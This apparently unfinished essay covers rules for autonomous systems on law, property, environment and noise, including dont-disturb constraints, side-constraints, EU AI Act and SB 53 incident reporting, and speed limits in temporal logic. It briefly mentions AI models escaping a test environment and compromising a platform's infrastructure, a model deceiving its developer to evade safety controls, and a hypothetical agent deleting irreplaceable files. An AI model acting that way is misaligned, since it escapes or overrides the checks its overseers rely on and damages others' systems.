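# Rules for autonomous AI systems beyond not harming people: the law, property, the environment and noise

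## What these restrictions are and why a capable system needs them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal someone has given it. Discussions of how to restrict such systems tend to begin, reasonably, with injury to people. But people also expect a driver to keep to the speed limit, a gardener to stay off the neighbour's land and a clerk not to throw away the accounts. Similar restrictions on autonomous systems cover the law, other people's property, the environment and noise. They apply to cars, drones and delivery robots, and to software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer on someone's behalf.

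The problem predates current systems. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes two examples. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil spill on a busy highway. A "softbot" (software robot) told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up to tape. Each system carried out its order but violated a requirement that the person giving the order took for granted and so never mentioned.

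### Two primitives: dont-disturb and restore

As a remedy, Weld and Etzioni proposed two instructions that a designer could add to any task. The stricter one, dont-disturb, takes a condition C and forbids the agent to make it false. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, after every step, C is still true of every object it was true of at the start. For the disk, C could be "this file is on tape, or it still exists".

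Suppose the softbot's planner considers deleting a paper that exists only on the disk. Deletion would make C false, so the planner has four possible responses, two of which don't work here. It could ignore the threat if the harmful effect were already true at the start, but the file exists. It could prevent a conditional effect from triggering, but deletion is unconditional. The remaining options are to copy the file to tape first, or to drop the action and look for another way to free the space. If no other way exists, the agent should refuse the job, because dont-disturb outranks direct orders.

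The instruction covers only what the agent does. If someone else has already left a private file readable, the agent doesn't have to lock it; it only has to avoid exposing more. This limit means that no set of don't-disturb constraints can contradict itself, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

Dont-disturb would be too strong for the pothole, because any repair blocks the road for a while and would therefore be forbidden. Weld and Etzioni's second primitive, restore, requires only that C be true again when the plan is finished, and it does not apply if the goal itself requires C to be false. Their household examples are hanging up the phone and closing the drawers. The planner first finds a safe way to do the job, then adds clean-up steps, and drops any clean-up it cannot achieve.

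This approach assumes that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has a predictable result. No highway meets these assumptions. Some damage is also legitimate, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, and Weld and Etzioni had no efficient way to compute how much was too much. They called the paper a call to arms and did not claim to have found the right formalisation. The distinction between things an agent must leave alone and things it must put back is still useful, however.

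### What Asimov's laws leave out

Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he set out in the 1942 science fiction story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

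As a specification (a written statement of what a system must and must not do), the laws have a large gap. If someone orders a robot to drive through a neighbour's hedge and nobody will be hurt, the First Law doesn't apply and the Second Law requires the robot to obey. The laws therefore not only fail to protect other people's property but also require robots to destroy it on command. A robot without orders might also break a window to save itself, because the Third Law protects the robot and no law protects the window. The laws also don't protect wildlife, limit noise or require robots to obey the speed limit.

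Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above the other three and protects humanity as a whole. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) dates it to 1985. This law might be stretched to cover a poisoned river, but it is harder to apply to a destroyed blackbird's nest or noise that keeps someone awake. An article in The Conversation argued that the laws are inadequate even for preventing harm to humans, because a care robot that obeyed them would have to stop a competent old person from taking a steep walk.

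Etzioni returned to the subject years later with replacement rules. The first, according to Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated*, would subject an AI system to "the full gamut of laws" that apply to its human operator. That rule covers trespass, traffic law and noise ordinances, though someone still has to find out what those laws require. Murphy and Woods (2009) argue in *Beyond Asimov* that Asimov's laws also omit what they call operational morality, the link between a robot's actions and the decisions of the people who build, commission, deploy and handle it, because the laws address only the robot. On that view, the pothole case also involves the decisions of whoever sent the robot onto a highway with no rule for clearing up.

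### Side-constraints, goals and penalties

An imaginary delivery company flies drones, drives small robots along pavements and uses a software agent to manage its schedules and customer records. Each system follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the system may meet. Most also contain a planner, a component that works out a sequence of actions in advance. The company wants parcels delivered quickly, so its engineers have given each planner a score to maximise, and saving time raises that score.

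One of the pavement robots can save three minutes by cutting across a flowerbed. Each minute is worth 0.20, so the shortcut is worth 0.60. To protect the flowers, the engineers subtract a penalty of 0.50 for crossing. The robot still gains 0.10 by crossing, so it crosses. They raise the penalty to 0.70, and the robot goes round. Then a customer pays for delivery by noon, which raises the value of a minute to 0.30 and the value of the shortcut to 0.90. The robot crosses again, even though the penalty has not changed.

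The penalty is a soft constraint because it only worsens an option's score. A hard constraint removes the option before the planner compares scores, so the robot goes round whether the rate is 0.20 a minute, 0.30 or any other figure.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) described rights as hard constraints of this kind. He called them side-constraints, meaning limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, not one more goal to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example that A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing three others. Someone whose goal was to minimise killings would have to kill B. In the delivery company, a system with the goal of minimising trampled flowerbeds would send one robot across a bed to block two others that were about to cross two more. A side-constraint would forbid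 sending the first robot across, whatever the others were doing.

Nozick justified side-constraints on the grounds that persons are separate and nobody may be sacrificed for somebody else's benefit. Tulips have no such standing, though their owner does, so engineers are borrowing the form of the idea more than its justification. Nozick was also less strict about some rights than the killing case suggests. The encyclopedia cites a chapter in which he allowed certain boundary crossings without consent, provided the victim was compensated. Lawyers would call this a liability rule, whereas a property rule requires the owner's agreement first. The 0.70 penalty is neither kind of rule, since it is only a number inside a planner and the gardener receives no compensation from it.

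A deployed system has rules with the same structure. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, contains a short list of hard constraints that work as "boundaries or filters" on the actions available. Claude should not weigh them against anything or treat them as goals to promote. Anthropic accepts the uncomfortable result that Claude should not undermine human oversight even to prevent someone else's attack with a biological weapon. Anthropic also notes that refusing to act always satisfies every hard constraint, just as doing nothing satisfies every dont-disturb. The list covers matters such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not ordinary property damage, noise or harm to the environment, which Anthropic leaves to the model's judgment. A company that wants a firm limit on, say, deleting customer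 records would have to add its own.

### Large penalties and small risks

In the flowerbed example, a larger penalty would keep the robot off the flowers but could also make it too cautious. If the engineers set the penalty at 1,000, no deadline will make the shortcut worthwhile. But suppose a permitted route along the edge of the bed carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that a wheel slips in. Its expected penalty is 1.00, more than the 0.90 it saves, so the robot takes the long way round. Engineers also need to know what rewards the penalty will compete with, and they may not learn the value of a saved minute until after the robot does. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which applies norms such as respect for private spaces to agents that learn by maximising reward, notes that in most cases the agent discovers the reward structure only as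 it goes.

Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints partly because planning with them can take less computation. A planner with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule, whereas one with a utility function (a score for every state of the world) must look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan. Constrained optimisation, which maximises a score within fixed limits, combines the two approaches.

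Constraints, however, have their own problem with risk. A rule that forbids only acts certain to trample a bed lets the robot take a 90 per cent chance of trampling one, while a rule that forbids any chance of trampling keeps the robot in the depot. To avoid both extremes, Barrington (2023) proposed in *Absolutist AI* that each act receive two scores, one for duty and one for value, with value used only to break ties in duty. The duty score is the seriousness of a violation multiplied by its probability, rounded to the nearest unit of some chosen size. If a trampled bed counts as 1 and the unit is 0.1, the one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip scores 0.001, which rounds to zero, so the robot may take the edge route. A 30 per cent chance scores 0.3, which rules the route out if another route scores lower. Destroying a colony of nesting birds might count as 1,000, in which case even a one-in-a-thousand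 chance scores 1 and is not rounded away.

This scheme misses small risks that add up through repetition. A robot that takes the edge route a thousand times will, on average, put a wheel in the bed once, even though the risk of each trip was rounded to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the risk already taken grows. For a fleet, somebody would have to track that total across all the robots.

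Barrington's main argument for absolute constraints less clearly applies to a rule against damaging flowerbeds. The argument concerns acts such as killing millions of people. If a system concludes that such an act is best, its goals are far more likely to be wrong than its conclusion is to be right, so an absolute ban will almost always improve its behaviour. The case for an absolute ban is weaker for flowerbeds, because a robot that swerves into one to avoid a cyclist is doing what everyone, including the gardener, would want. A hard constraint on an everyday matter therefore needs either written exceptions or a place in an ordering of rules. Such a rule can be hard without being important, because "hard" describes only how the planner treats it when it applies.

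### Why autonomy raises the need

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) ties a system's degree of autonomy to the range of goals it can pursue, so a car that overtakes and handles intersections has much more autonomy than one that only keeps its lane. Each added ability also brings new ways to do damage, so competence at the task does not reduce the need for restrictions and may well increase it. For example, a delivery trolley on rails cannot trample a garden, but a robot that can climb kerbs can reach the flowerbed, and a better planner will find the shortcut that a worse one missed.

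Employers don't need to tell human couriers to keep out of flower beds, because couriers have common sense. When a robot goes out alone, nobody is there to supply what its instructions left out. Weld and Etzioni considered having engineers make each behaviour harmless by hand, but objected that a general-purpose agent would need this work repeated for every goal and for every user with a different notion of harm.

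Restrictions also matter because many systems may act at once. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents, potentially billions of them, may make rapid small decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together, even if every agent complies with existing law, because lawmakers wrote those laws for humans. This is a forecast, but ordinary behavior could produce the effect. A single drone over a street at seven in the morning would disturb few people, but two hundred drones following the same sensible policy to the same quiet route would make the street unpleasant to live in. Copies also share faults, so a policy that mistakes flowerbeds for rough grass will do so all over town on the same day.

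### Four kinds of restriction

The delivery company's restrictions fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in what a system has to know in order to keep them.

| Kind | Example in the delivery company | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | A pavement robot's top speed | The current speed and the limit at that spot |
| Protected things | Gardens, parked cars, nesting sites, customer records | Where the thing is and whether the action would alter it |
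| Cumulative limits | Drone noise over one street in one night | A running total across the whole fleet |
| General duties | Obeying the law | Knowledge of the law and judgment about how it applies |

The dont-disturb form suits fixed limits and protected things well. Sifakis calls such standing requirements "invariant goals", which an agent must maintain at every moment and never completes, unlike "transient goals" such as parking or delivering a parcel.

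Cumulative limits are hard to express as restrictions on a single agent. If a street can tolerate forty flights a night, the forty-first breaks the limit even though it is no louder than the first, and a planner that tracks only its own drone cannot tell them apart. Weld and Etzioni's assumption that the agent is the sole cause of change fails here because other drones add to the total.

Nobody can write out the condition C in full for general duties, and the penalty for breaking the law is a poor substitute. Sifakis distinguishes physical constraints, such as a concrete barrier, which no agent can violate, from norms, which an agent can violate but then faces a sanction. In his framework, an agent can use its value system to weigh the gain against the sanction. That may describe how some drivers behave, but a company van designed this way would treat every parking fine as a fee and stop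 in the bus lane whenever its parcels were worth more than the ticket. Damage that no law or list mentions needs a different approach, and researchers have tried to measure side effects, the changes to the world that a task did not call for.

A single action can fall under more than one kind of restriction. When the company's software agent deletes an old customer file, it may be destroying a record the company cannot replace, doing what privacy law requires, or both.

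## Listing the restrictions that apply

Before the delivery company's engineers can build any rule into a machine, someone has to find out which ones apply. No authority keeps a complete list. The rules come from parliaments, town councils, neighbours, standards bodies and the company itself, and many were written without robots in mind.

### Where the rules come from and whom they bind

Statutes are the easiest restrictions to find. Traffic, aviation, wildlife and data protection laws apply to everyone in the country, and the company's lawyers can look them up. Permits and licences add conditions that apply only to the holder. An aviation authority might let the company fly three named routes and give a rival different ones, so engineers can't copy another firm's list. Local ordinances differ from town to town and often govern pavements and quiet hours.

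Private rights are harder to find. For example, a robot's map may show a footpath through a housing estate but not that the residents own it and can close it. Product standards cover things like brakes and batteries, and are often voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory. The company's own policies cover the rest. For instance, they may ban deleting any record that has no backup.

Each of these rules binds a person or a firm, not the robot, because a machine has no money to pay a fine. The list should name the party each rule binds. The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. A company that builds its own scheduling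 agent and uses it is both. Other fields of law divide duties similarly. A braking standard binds the manufacturer, a flight permit binds the operator, and a parking penalty may go to the vehicle's registered owner.

The party bound by a rule often can't build it into the system. A manufacturer that sells the same robot in forty towns won't know that one of them has a limit of 4 km/h outside its primary school. The delivery company knows the limit but may not have access to the speed controller. Their contract therefore has to specify who enters local limits and who checks them when the council changes them.

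### The operational design domain

A company can keep many rules by not operating where it would break them. The operational design domain is the set of places, times and conditions for which a system's makers designed it. Suppose the pavement robot's cameras can't reliably distinguish a lawn from a path in heavy rain. The engineers could spend a year improving the cameras, or the company could keep the robots indoors when it rains. Keeping them indoors means fewer deliveries, but it protects the lawns immediately and doesn't require programming property law into the robots.

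For a drone, the domain might be two approved corridors in daylight with wind below a set speed. For the scheduling agent, it would be a list of databases, accounts and working hours. The AI Act has a similar legal concept, the "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider states in its instructions. A company that sends a robot out in weather those instructions exclude takes on a risk that the provider did not accept.

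The method depends on the system detecting when it leaves its domain and having an acceptable fallback. Rain can start halfway through a delivery, and a robot that stops where it is may block somebody's drive. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the signal may fail. Its developers derived safety requirements from the hazards, which included hitting mine infrastructure and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. Much of the work went into making sure the drone could retrace its path and land safely after a failure. The delivery company needs a similar fallback for each limit of its domain.

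Some rules apply in every domain. The scheduling agent can't do its job without handling customer records, so data protection rules always apply to it. People live beside every pavement, so noise rules apply there too.

### Eliciting rules from the people affected

Lawyers can find the statutes, but they are less likely to know that a robot waiting outside a mosque on a Friday will be in people's way. Townsend and colleagues devised a method for collecting social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre keep to a diet and training programme.

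The team first chose the ethical principles relevant to the centre, such as dignity, autonomy and avoiding harm. They then checked the robot's capabilities and surroundings for places where those principles raised a practical concern. They turned the concerns into draft rules and revised them, among themselves and with outside experts. They ended up with nine rules and built software that enforces them while the robot runs.

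Each rule has a default followed by exceptions, in the form "when this happens, then do that, unless some condition holds, in which case do something else". A rule can also have a scope, such as daytime or mealtimes, outside which it is switched off. One of the nine applies during training and reads, in paraphrase:

- If the patient is not exercising, wait one minute and show the next exercise,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case offer encouragement,
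- unless the robot has already offered encouragement, in which case ask through the screen what the patient would like,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

The order of the exceptions matters because a later one overrides an earlier one. De Sanctis and colleagues meant the robot to reach the nurse clause only after trying encouragement, so that it could tell poor motivation from injury. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program, outside the SLEEC rules. This precaution is sensible to copy because a chain of exceptions should not delay the response to an emergency.

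The delivery company could write a rule of the same form. If something blocks the pavement, the robot waits, unless it has already waited two minutes, in which case it turns back, unless turning back would take it across a garden, in which case it stays put and calls an operator. An engineer might accept that rule, but a wheelchair user at the consultation would point out that the waiting robot also blocks the pavement, and the company would add another exception. How well the method works depends on who is consulted, and experts alone would probably miss a good deal of what the neighbours know.

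### Harm to things under the EU AI Act

The list also has to include law written specifically for AI. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to property is enough by itself, so a provider may have to report a wrecked building even if nobody was inside.

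The Act does not define "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. Cultural value, permanence, people's livelihoods and knock-on damage also count.

This test gives odd results for cheap items. If a robot smashes a €40 garden pot, the damage counts as serious because the pot is useless and the loss is 100 per cent of its price. If the robot then scrapes a €60,000 car and the respray costs €2,400, the damage does not count as serious because it is 4 per cent of the car's price and the car still drives. A footnote in the draft adds that seriousness should generally reflect the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. This would presumably exclude the pot, but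 the draft sets no minimum sum.

The Commission draws its criteria for environmental harm from existing directives on environmental liability and environmental crime. The criteria are the earlier condition of the place, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed. Contaminated water or a disrupted ecosystem could qualify. The criteria do not mention noise, so they would be hard to apply to a drone that wakes a street every night. The property criteria do not mention data, but under the critical infrastructure criteria, the permanent loss of essential records, such as patient data, is a sign that a disruption is irreversible.

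Article 73 requires the provider to report serious harm to property or the environment as soon as it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The first report can be incomplete. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the deployer's role is to tell the provider promptly and, if it can't reach the provider, to work with the authority.

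These duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national preparations. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for incident reporting and still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft.

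Even then, little of this will apply to the delivery company's machines. Under Article 2(2), only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 73 is not among them. Section B covers motor vehicles and civil aviation, including drones. Orrick's *Digital Omnibus Finalizes 8 Compliance Changes* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also moved machinery there. Pavement robots may well count as machinery, so most of the company's duties will come from aviation and machinery law. Its scheduling agent would be high-risk only if it did something on the Annex III list, such as allocating work to staff according to their behaviour, and planning drone routes doesn't obviously qualify.

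Providers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have the same 15 days to report serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

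Cumulative harm is another gap. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance assumes one system and one event. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination.

### California's billion-dollar threshold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also counts damage to property, but only as part of "catastrophic risk". Mayer Brown (2025) summarises this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, through a single incident of certain listed kinds. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, according to PolicyRisk's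 *California SB 53*. The definition does not list environmental damage separately.

California's frontier AI law binds developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not bind a delivery company that only used such a model. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, certain security and control failures that cause death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Developers therefore have to report property damage alone only if it exceeds $1 billion.

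SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is still in force. A federal executive order of December 2025 against state AI regulation threatened it (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was advising California in November on how to implement it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The threshold may change, since a state department will review the law's definitions every year from January 2027. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has already asked the state to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Such conduct could do far less than a billion dollars of damage.

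### A sample register

The delivery company's list will therefore come mostly from ordinary law, permits and its own decisions. The register below is set in an imaginary EU town, and its local speeds, distances and counts are invented. The one-month period for erasing data comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the 15 days from the AI Act.

Every row needs a measurable quantity, because an engineer cannot test an instruction like "drive considerately". The exceptions need as much care as the rules. Without an exception, for example, the backup policy would forbid a deletion that the GDPR requires.

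| Rule | Source | Whom it binds | Measurable quantity | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement robots keep to 6 km/h | Town ordinance | The company, as operator | Speed in km/h | Limit drops to 4 km/h outside the school |
| Robots do not set out in heavy rain | Manufacturer's instructions (operational design domain) | The company, as operator | Rainfall in mm per hour | A robot already out parks clear of drives and crossings |
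| Robots can stop within one metre | Product standard, made binding by contract | The manufacturer | Stopping distance at top speed | None |
| Robots stay off private gardens | Landowners' property rights | The company, answerable to the landowner | Distance past the boundary in metres | Owner's permission; swerving to avoid a person |
| Drones stay in approved corridors | Flight authorisation | The company, as operator | Distance from the corridor's edge in metres | Emergency landing |
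| At most 40 drone flights over a street per night | Condition of the town's permit | The company, for its whole fleet | Flights per street, 22:00 to 06:00 | Urgent medical deliveries |
| No flights near marked nests in the breeding season | Conservation permit | The company, as operator | Distance from the nest in metres; date | Emergency landing |
| Erase a customer's data on a valid request | GDPR | The company, as holder of the data | Days since the request; limit one month | Records that tax law requires the company to keep |
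| Delete no record without a tested backup | Company policy | Staff who configure the scheduling agent | Number of records deleted with no backup | Erasure that the GDPR requires |
| Report serious harm to property or the environment | AI Act, Article 73, from December 2027 at the earliest | The provider of a high-risk system; the company informs the provider | Days since either became aware; limit 15 | Drones, vehicles and machinery, which have their own legislation |

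## Writing speed limits and traffic law as rules a machine can check

The delivery company's register gives each rule a measurable quantity, but engineers must also write each rule as a formula before a program can check it against a record of what the machine did. They usually write these formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must hold always, eventually or until something happens. A speed limit is probably the easiest traffic rule to write this way, but engineers still have to settle several questions that the legislators left open.

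### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised German motorway rules in 2020 in four steps. They extracted the separate rules from the legal text, replaced vague terms with concrete ones, defined predicates (statements that are true or false of a vehicle at a given moment) and combined the predicates into formulas. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues regard this method as a standard for later work.

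Suppose the company buys a self-driving van, and the law sets a limit of 50 km/h in towns. The measurable quantities are the van's speed v, its position x and the limit L at that position. The predicate is v ≤ L(x). The law permits no moment of speeding, so the operator is "always", and the rule becomes:

always ( v(t) ≤ L(x(t)) )

The formula for a speed limit requires the van's speed at every time t to be at most the limit at its position. It is written in signal temporal logic (STL), which handles continuously changing quantities and lets an engineer attach times to the operators. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula of the same form for keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle.

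A rule written with the wrong operator can allow what it was meant to forbid. A van can satisfy "Whenever the light is red, the van eventually stops" by running the light and parking an hour later. To prevent this, the formula needs to specify a place or a deadline for the stop. *TR2MTL* (2024), which presents a system for translating traffic rules, rejects the older linear temporal logic for timed rules because that logic's operators can't include a duration.

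Exceptions are written as conditions. The engineers write that the pavement robot's speed is at most 4 km/h whenever it is outside the school and at most 6 km/h whenever it is anywhere else. Road markings are harder to formalise. Zin and colleagues collected twenty rules that German courts had drawn from the solid white line alone. A driver must not cross the line to overtake or turn left, but may cross it where it marks the edge of the carriageway, unless it marks the left-hand edge and the driver wants to park on the verge behind it. A properly stored load may stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. A predicate for "the line is solid and white" is therefore nearly useless without others for where the line is and what the driver is trying to do.

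### The robustness margin

An STL formula can also yield a number, the robustness margin, that shows by how much the van kept or broke the rule. For the speed limit, a program subtracts the speed from the limit at each reading and takes the smallest result, because the rule must hold at every moment. If the van records 48, 50 and 52 km/h in a 50 zone, the differences are 2, 0 and −2, so the margin is −2. Readings of 48, 49 and 47 would give +1. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, consider this useful for rules such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, where a yes or no leaves out most of what matters. However, the margin doesn't show how long a violation lasted, so a van that reaches 52 for one second gets the same −2 as one that drives at 52 all afternoon.

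Finally, adding a tolerance can turn a violation into compliance. Suppose the engineers think a single reading of 52 is too trivial to count, and relax the rule so that the speed must always return to the limit within one second. Readings arrive once a second, and the next one is 49. The program now takes the better margin from each pair of neighbouring readings, which gives 2, 0 and 1, and then takes the worst of those. The overall margin rises from −2 to 0, which counts as compliance. The extra second may be sensible engineering, but parliament did not vote for it.

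The formula also needs a tolerance for measurement error, subtracted from the limit when planning a speed and added to it when checking for a violation. If the van's speed sensor can be wrong by 1 km/h, the planner should aim for 49 km/h to keep the true speed within the 50 km/h limit. An inspector with an equally imprecise instrument should allege a violation only if the reading is above 51 km/h. If a company builds the inspector's tolerance into its planner, the van will be allowed to exceed the limit.

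### Braking before the sign

The formula mentions only the present moment, yet a van can't obey it without looking ahead. Suppose the limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h and the van brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s². In metres per second the speeds are 13.9 and 8.3. The braking distance is the difference of their squares divided by twice the deceleration:

(13.9² − 8.3²) / (2 × 2) ≈ 31 metres

The van must start braking about 31 metres before the sign, where 50 km/h is still legal. Half a second of delay between decision and braking adds 7 metres. A planner that brakes only after detecting a violation will break the rule at every reduction in the limit.

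Engineers can handle this by deriving a second, stricter rule from the first. At a distance d metres before the sign, the square of the speed must not exceed the square of the new limit plus 2 × 2 × d, with both speeds in metres per second. Fifteen metres before the sign, the maximum is 41 km/h. A van that stays within this limit can always slow to 30 km/h by the sign without braking harder than planned.

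All of this assumes that the van has the sign's limit in time to slow down. If its camera can't read the sign until 20 metres away, the van must either brake at about 3.1 m/s², which will surprise whoever is behind, or pass the sign at 38 km/h, with a margin of −8. An accurate map avoids the problem by storing the limit in advance.

### Knowing which limit applies

In practice, the van has only an estimate of L(x), the limit in the formula. The EU's technical rules for Intelligent Speed Assistance, a device that helps drivers keep to the limit, define both the limit and the estimate. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the "applicable speed limit" is the legal maximum for that road and category of vehicle, and the "perceived speed limit" is whatever the system has determined it to be. A program on board can compute a margin only against the perceived limit, but the police will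 use the applicable one.

The speed limit a car's software uses can differ greatly from the legal one. A Belgian road-safety group tested Tesla's driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), around Brussels in 2026. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones, at 44 km/h on average, and displayed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of them. An on-board check would have passed much of this speeding, even with a correct formula and correct arithmetic, because it would have used the wrong limit.

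Temporary signs are a common cause of errors in speed-limit maps, because roadworks appear faster than map-makers can record them. Camera systems make other mistakes, such as applying a limit meant for lorries or for a slip road. The EU rules address some of these problems by listing the national and regional variants of each sign, including electronic ones. They also count a sign as applicable only if it covers the vehicle's category and at least one lane of the carriageway it is on.

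When map and camera disagree, the cautious policy is to use the lower limit. This is a good default in towns, where it adds only a little time to the trip. On a fast road, a falsely detected 30 sign could make the van brake hard in front of a lorry, so there the engineers might have it slow gradually while it looks for a second sign. Tesla chose another fallback. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, the car may adapt its speed to other traffic when the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate, and Traficom notes that this deviates from current legislation. Other drivers' speed is some evidence of the limit, but it is poor evidence on roads where most people speed.

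### A rule without a number

A German rule on overtaking allows a driver to move into the left lane only if "no following road user shall be endangered", but it specifies nothing measurable. Rizaldi and colleagues formalised the rule with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Sogokon and colleagues point out that Rizaldi's team first had to decide what "endangered" meant, a step the team called concretisation.

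Suppose the company's van is travelling at 50 km/h and is about to pull into the left lane, 15 metres ahead of a car approaching at 70 km/h. On one reading of "endangered", the driver behind is endangered if they could not slow to 50 km/h in time, which depends on how quickly they react and how hard they can legally be expected to brake. A stricter reading also covers the possibility that the van makes an emergency stop just after changing lanes. The figures below are illustrative.

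| The following driver is safe if they can... | Gap needed | Margin with a gap of 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 50 km/h after a 1-second reaction, braking at 3 m/s² | 11 m | +4 m |
| Slow to 50 km/h after a 2-second reaction, braking at 1.5 m/s² | 21 m | −6 m |
| Stop behind the van if it brakes at 7 m/s², reacting in 1 second and braking equally hard | 33 m | −18 m |

The same manoeuvre is lawful on the first line of the table and a clear violation on the other two. The table leaves out other choices. "Following" might cover only the nearest vehicle or also the motorcyclist behind it. If the limit is 50, the approaching car is speeding, and the engineers have to decide whether the van must still leave it the longer gap. It probably must, since "road user" is not restricted to people who obey the law. Isabelle can check that a conclusion follows from the definition the engineers chose, but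 not that the definition matches what the law means.

Legislators and courts have the best claim to choose the figures, and they sometimes do. For example, one of the rules that Zin and colleagues collected forbids stopping less than 3 metres from the solid white line. More often they deliberately leave a term vague so that it can cover situations nobody foresaw. Sogokon and colleagues observe that, for human drivers, the driving examiner then interprets the term and watches for violations of that interpretation.

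Manufacturers have been filling the gap for machines. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, proposed its own reading of the "reasonable care" that drivers owe one another. Its five rules include "do not cut-in recklessly" and "right-of-way is given, not taken", with formulas for quantities such as the minimum safe distance. Critics objected that the rules ensure the car is not to blame for an accident, which is a weaker aim than avoiding the accident. Manufacturers do have an interest in avoiding blame. They also have an interest in short gaps between vehicles, because a car that waits for a gap of 33 metres will spend a long time behind slow vehicles.

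Engineers have to choose a number because the program won't run without one. They can publish the number and its assumptions, and have someone other than the manufacturer approve it. Manas and colleagues describe a project in which legal experts validated the formal rules, which helps make any thresholds legally defensible. If a later court ruling requires a different number, engineers should be able to change it without redesigning the van.

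### Which traffic rules researchers have formalised

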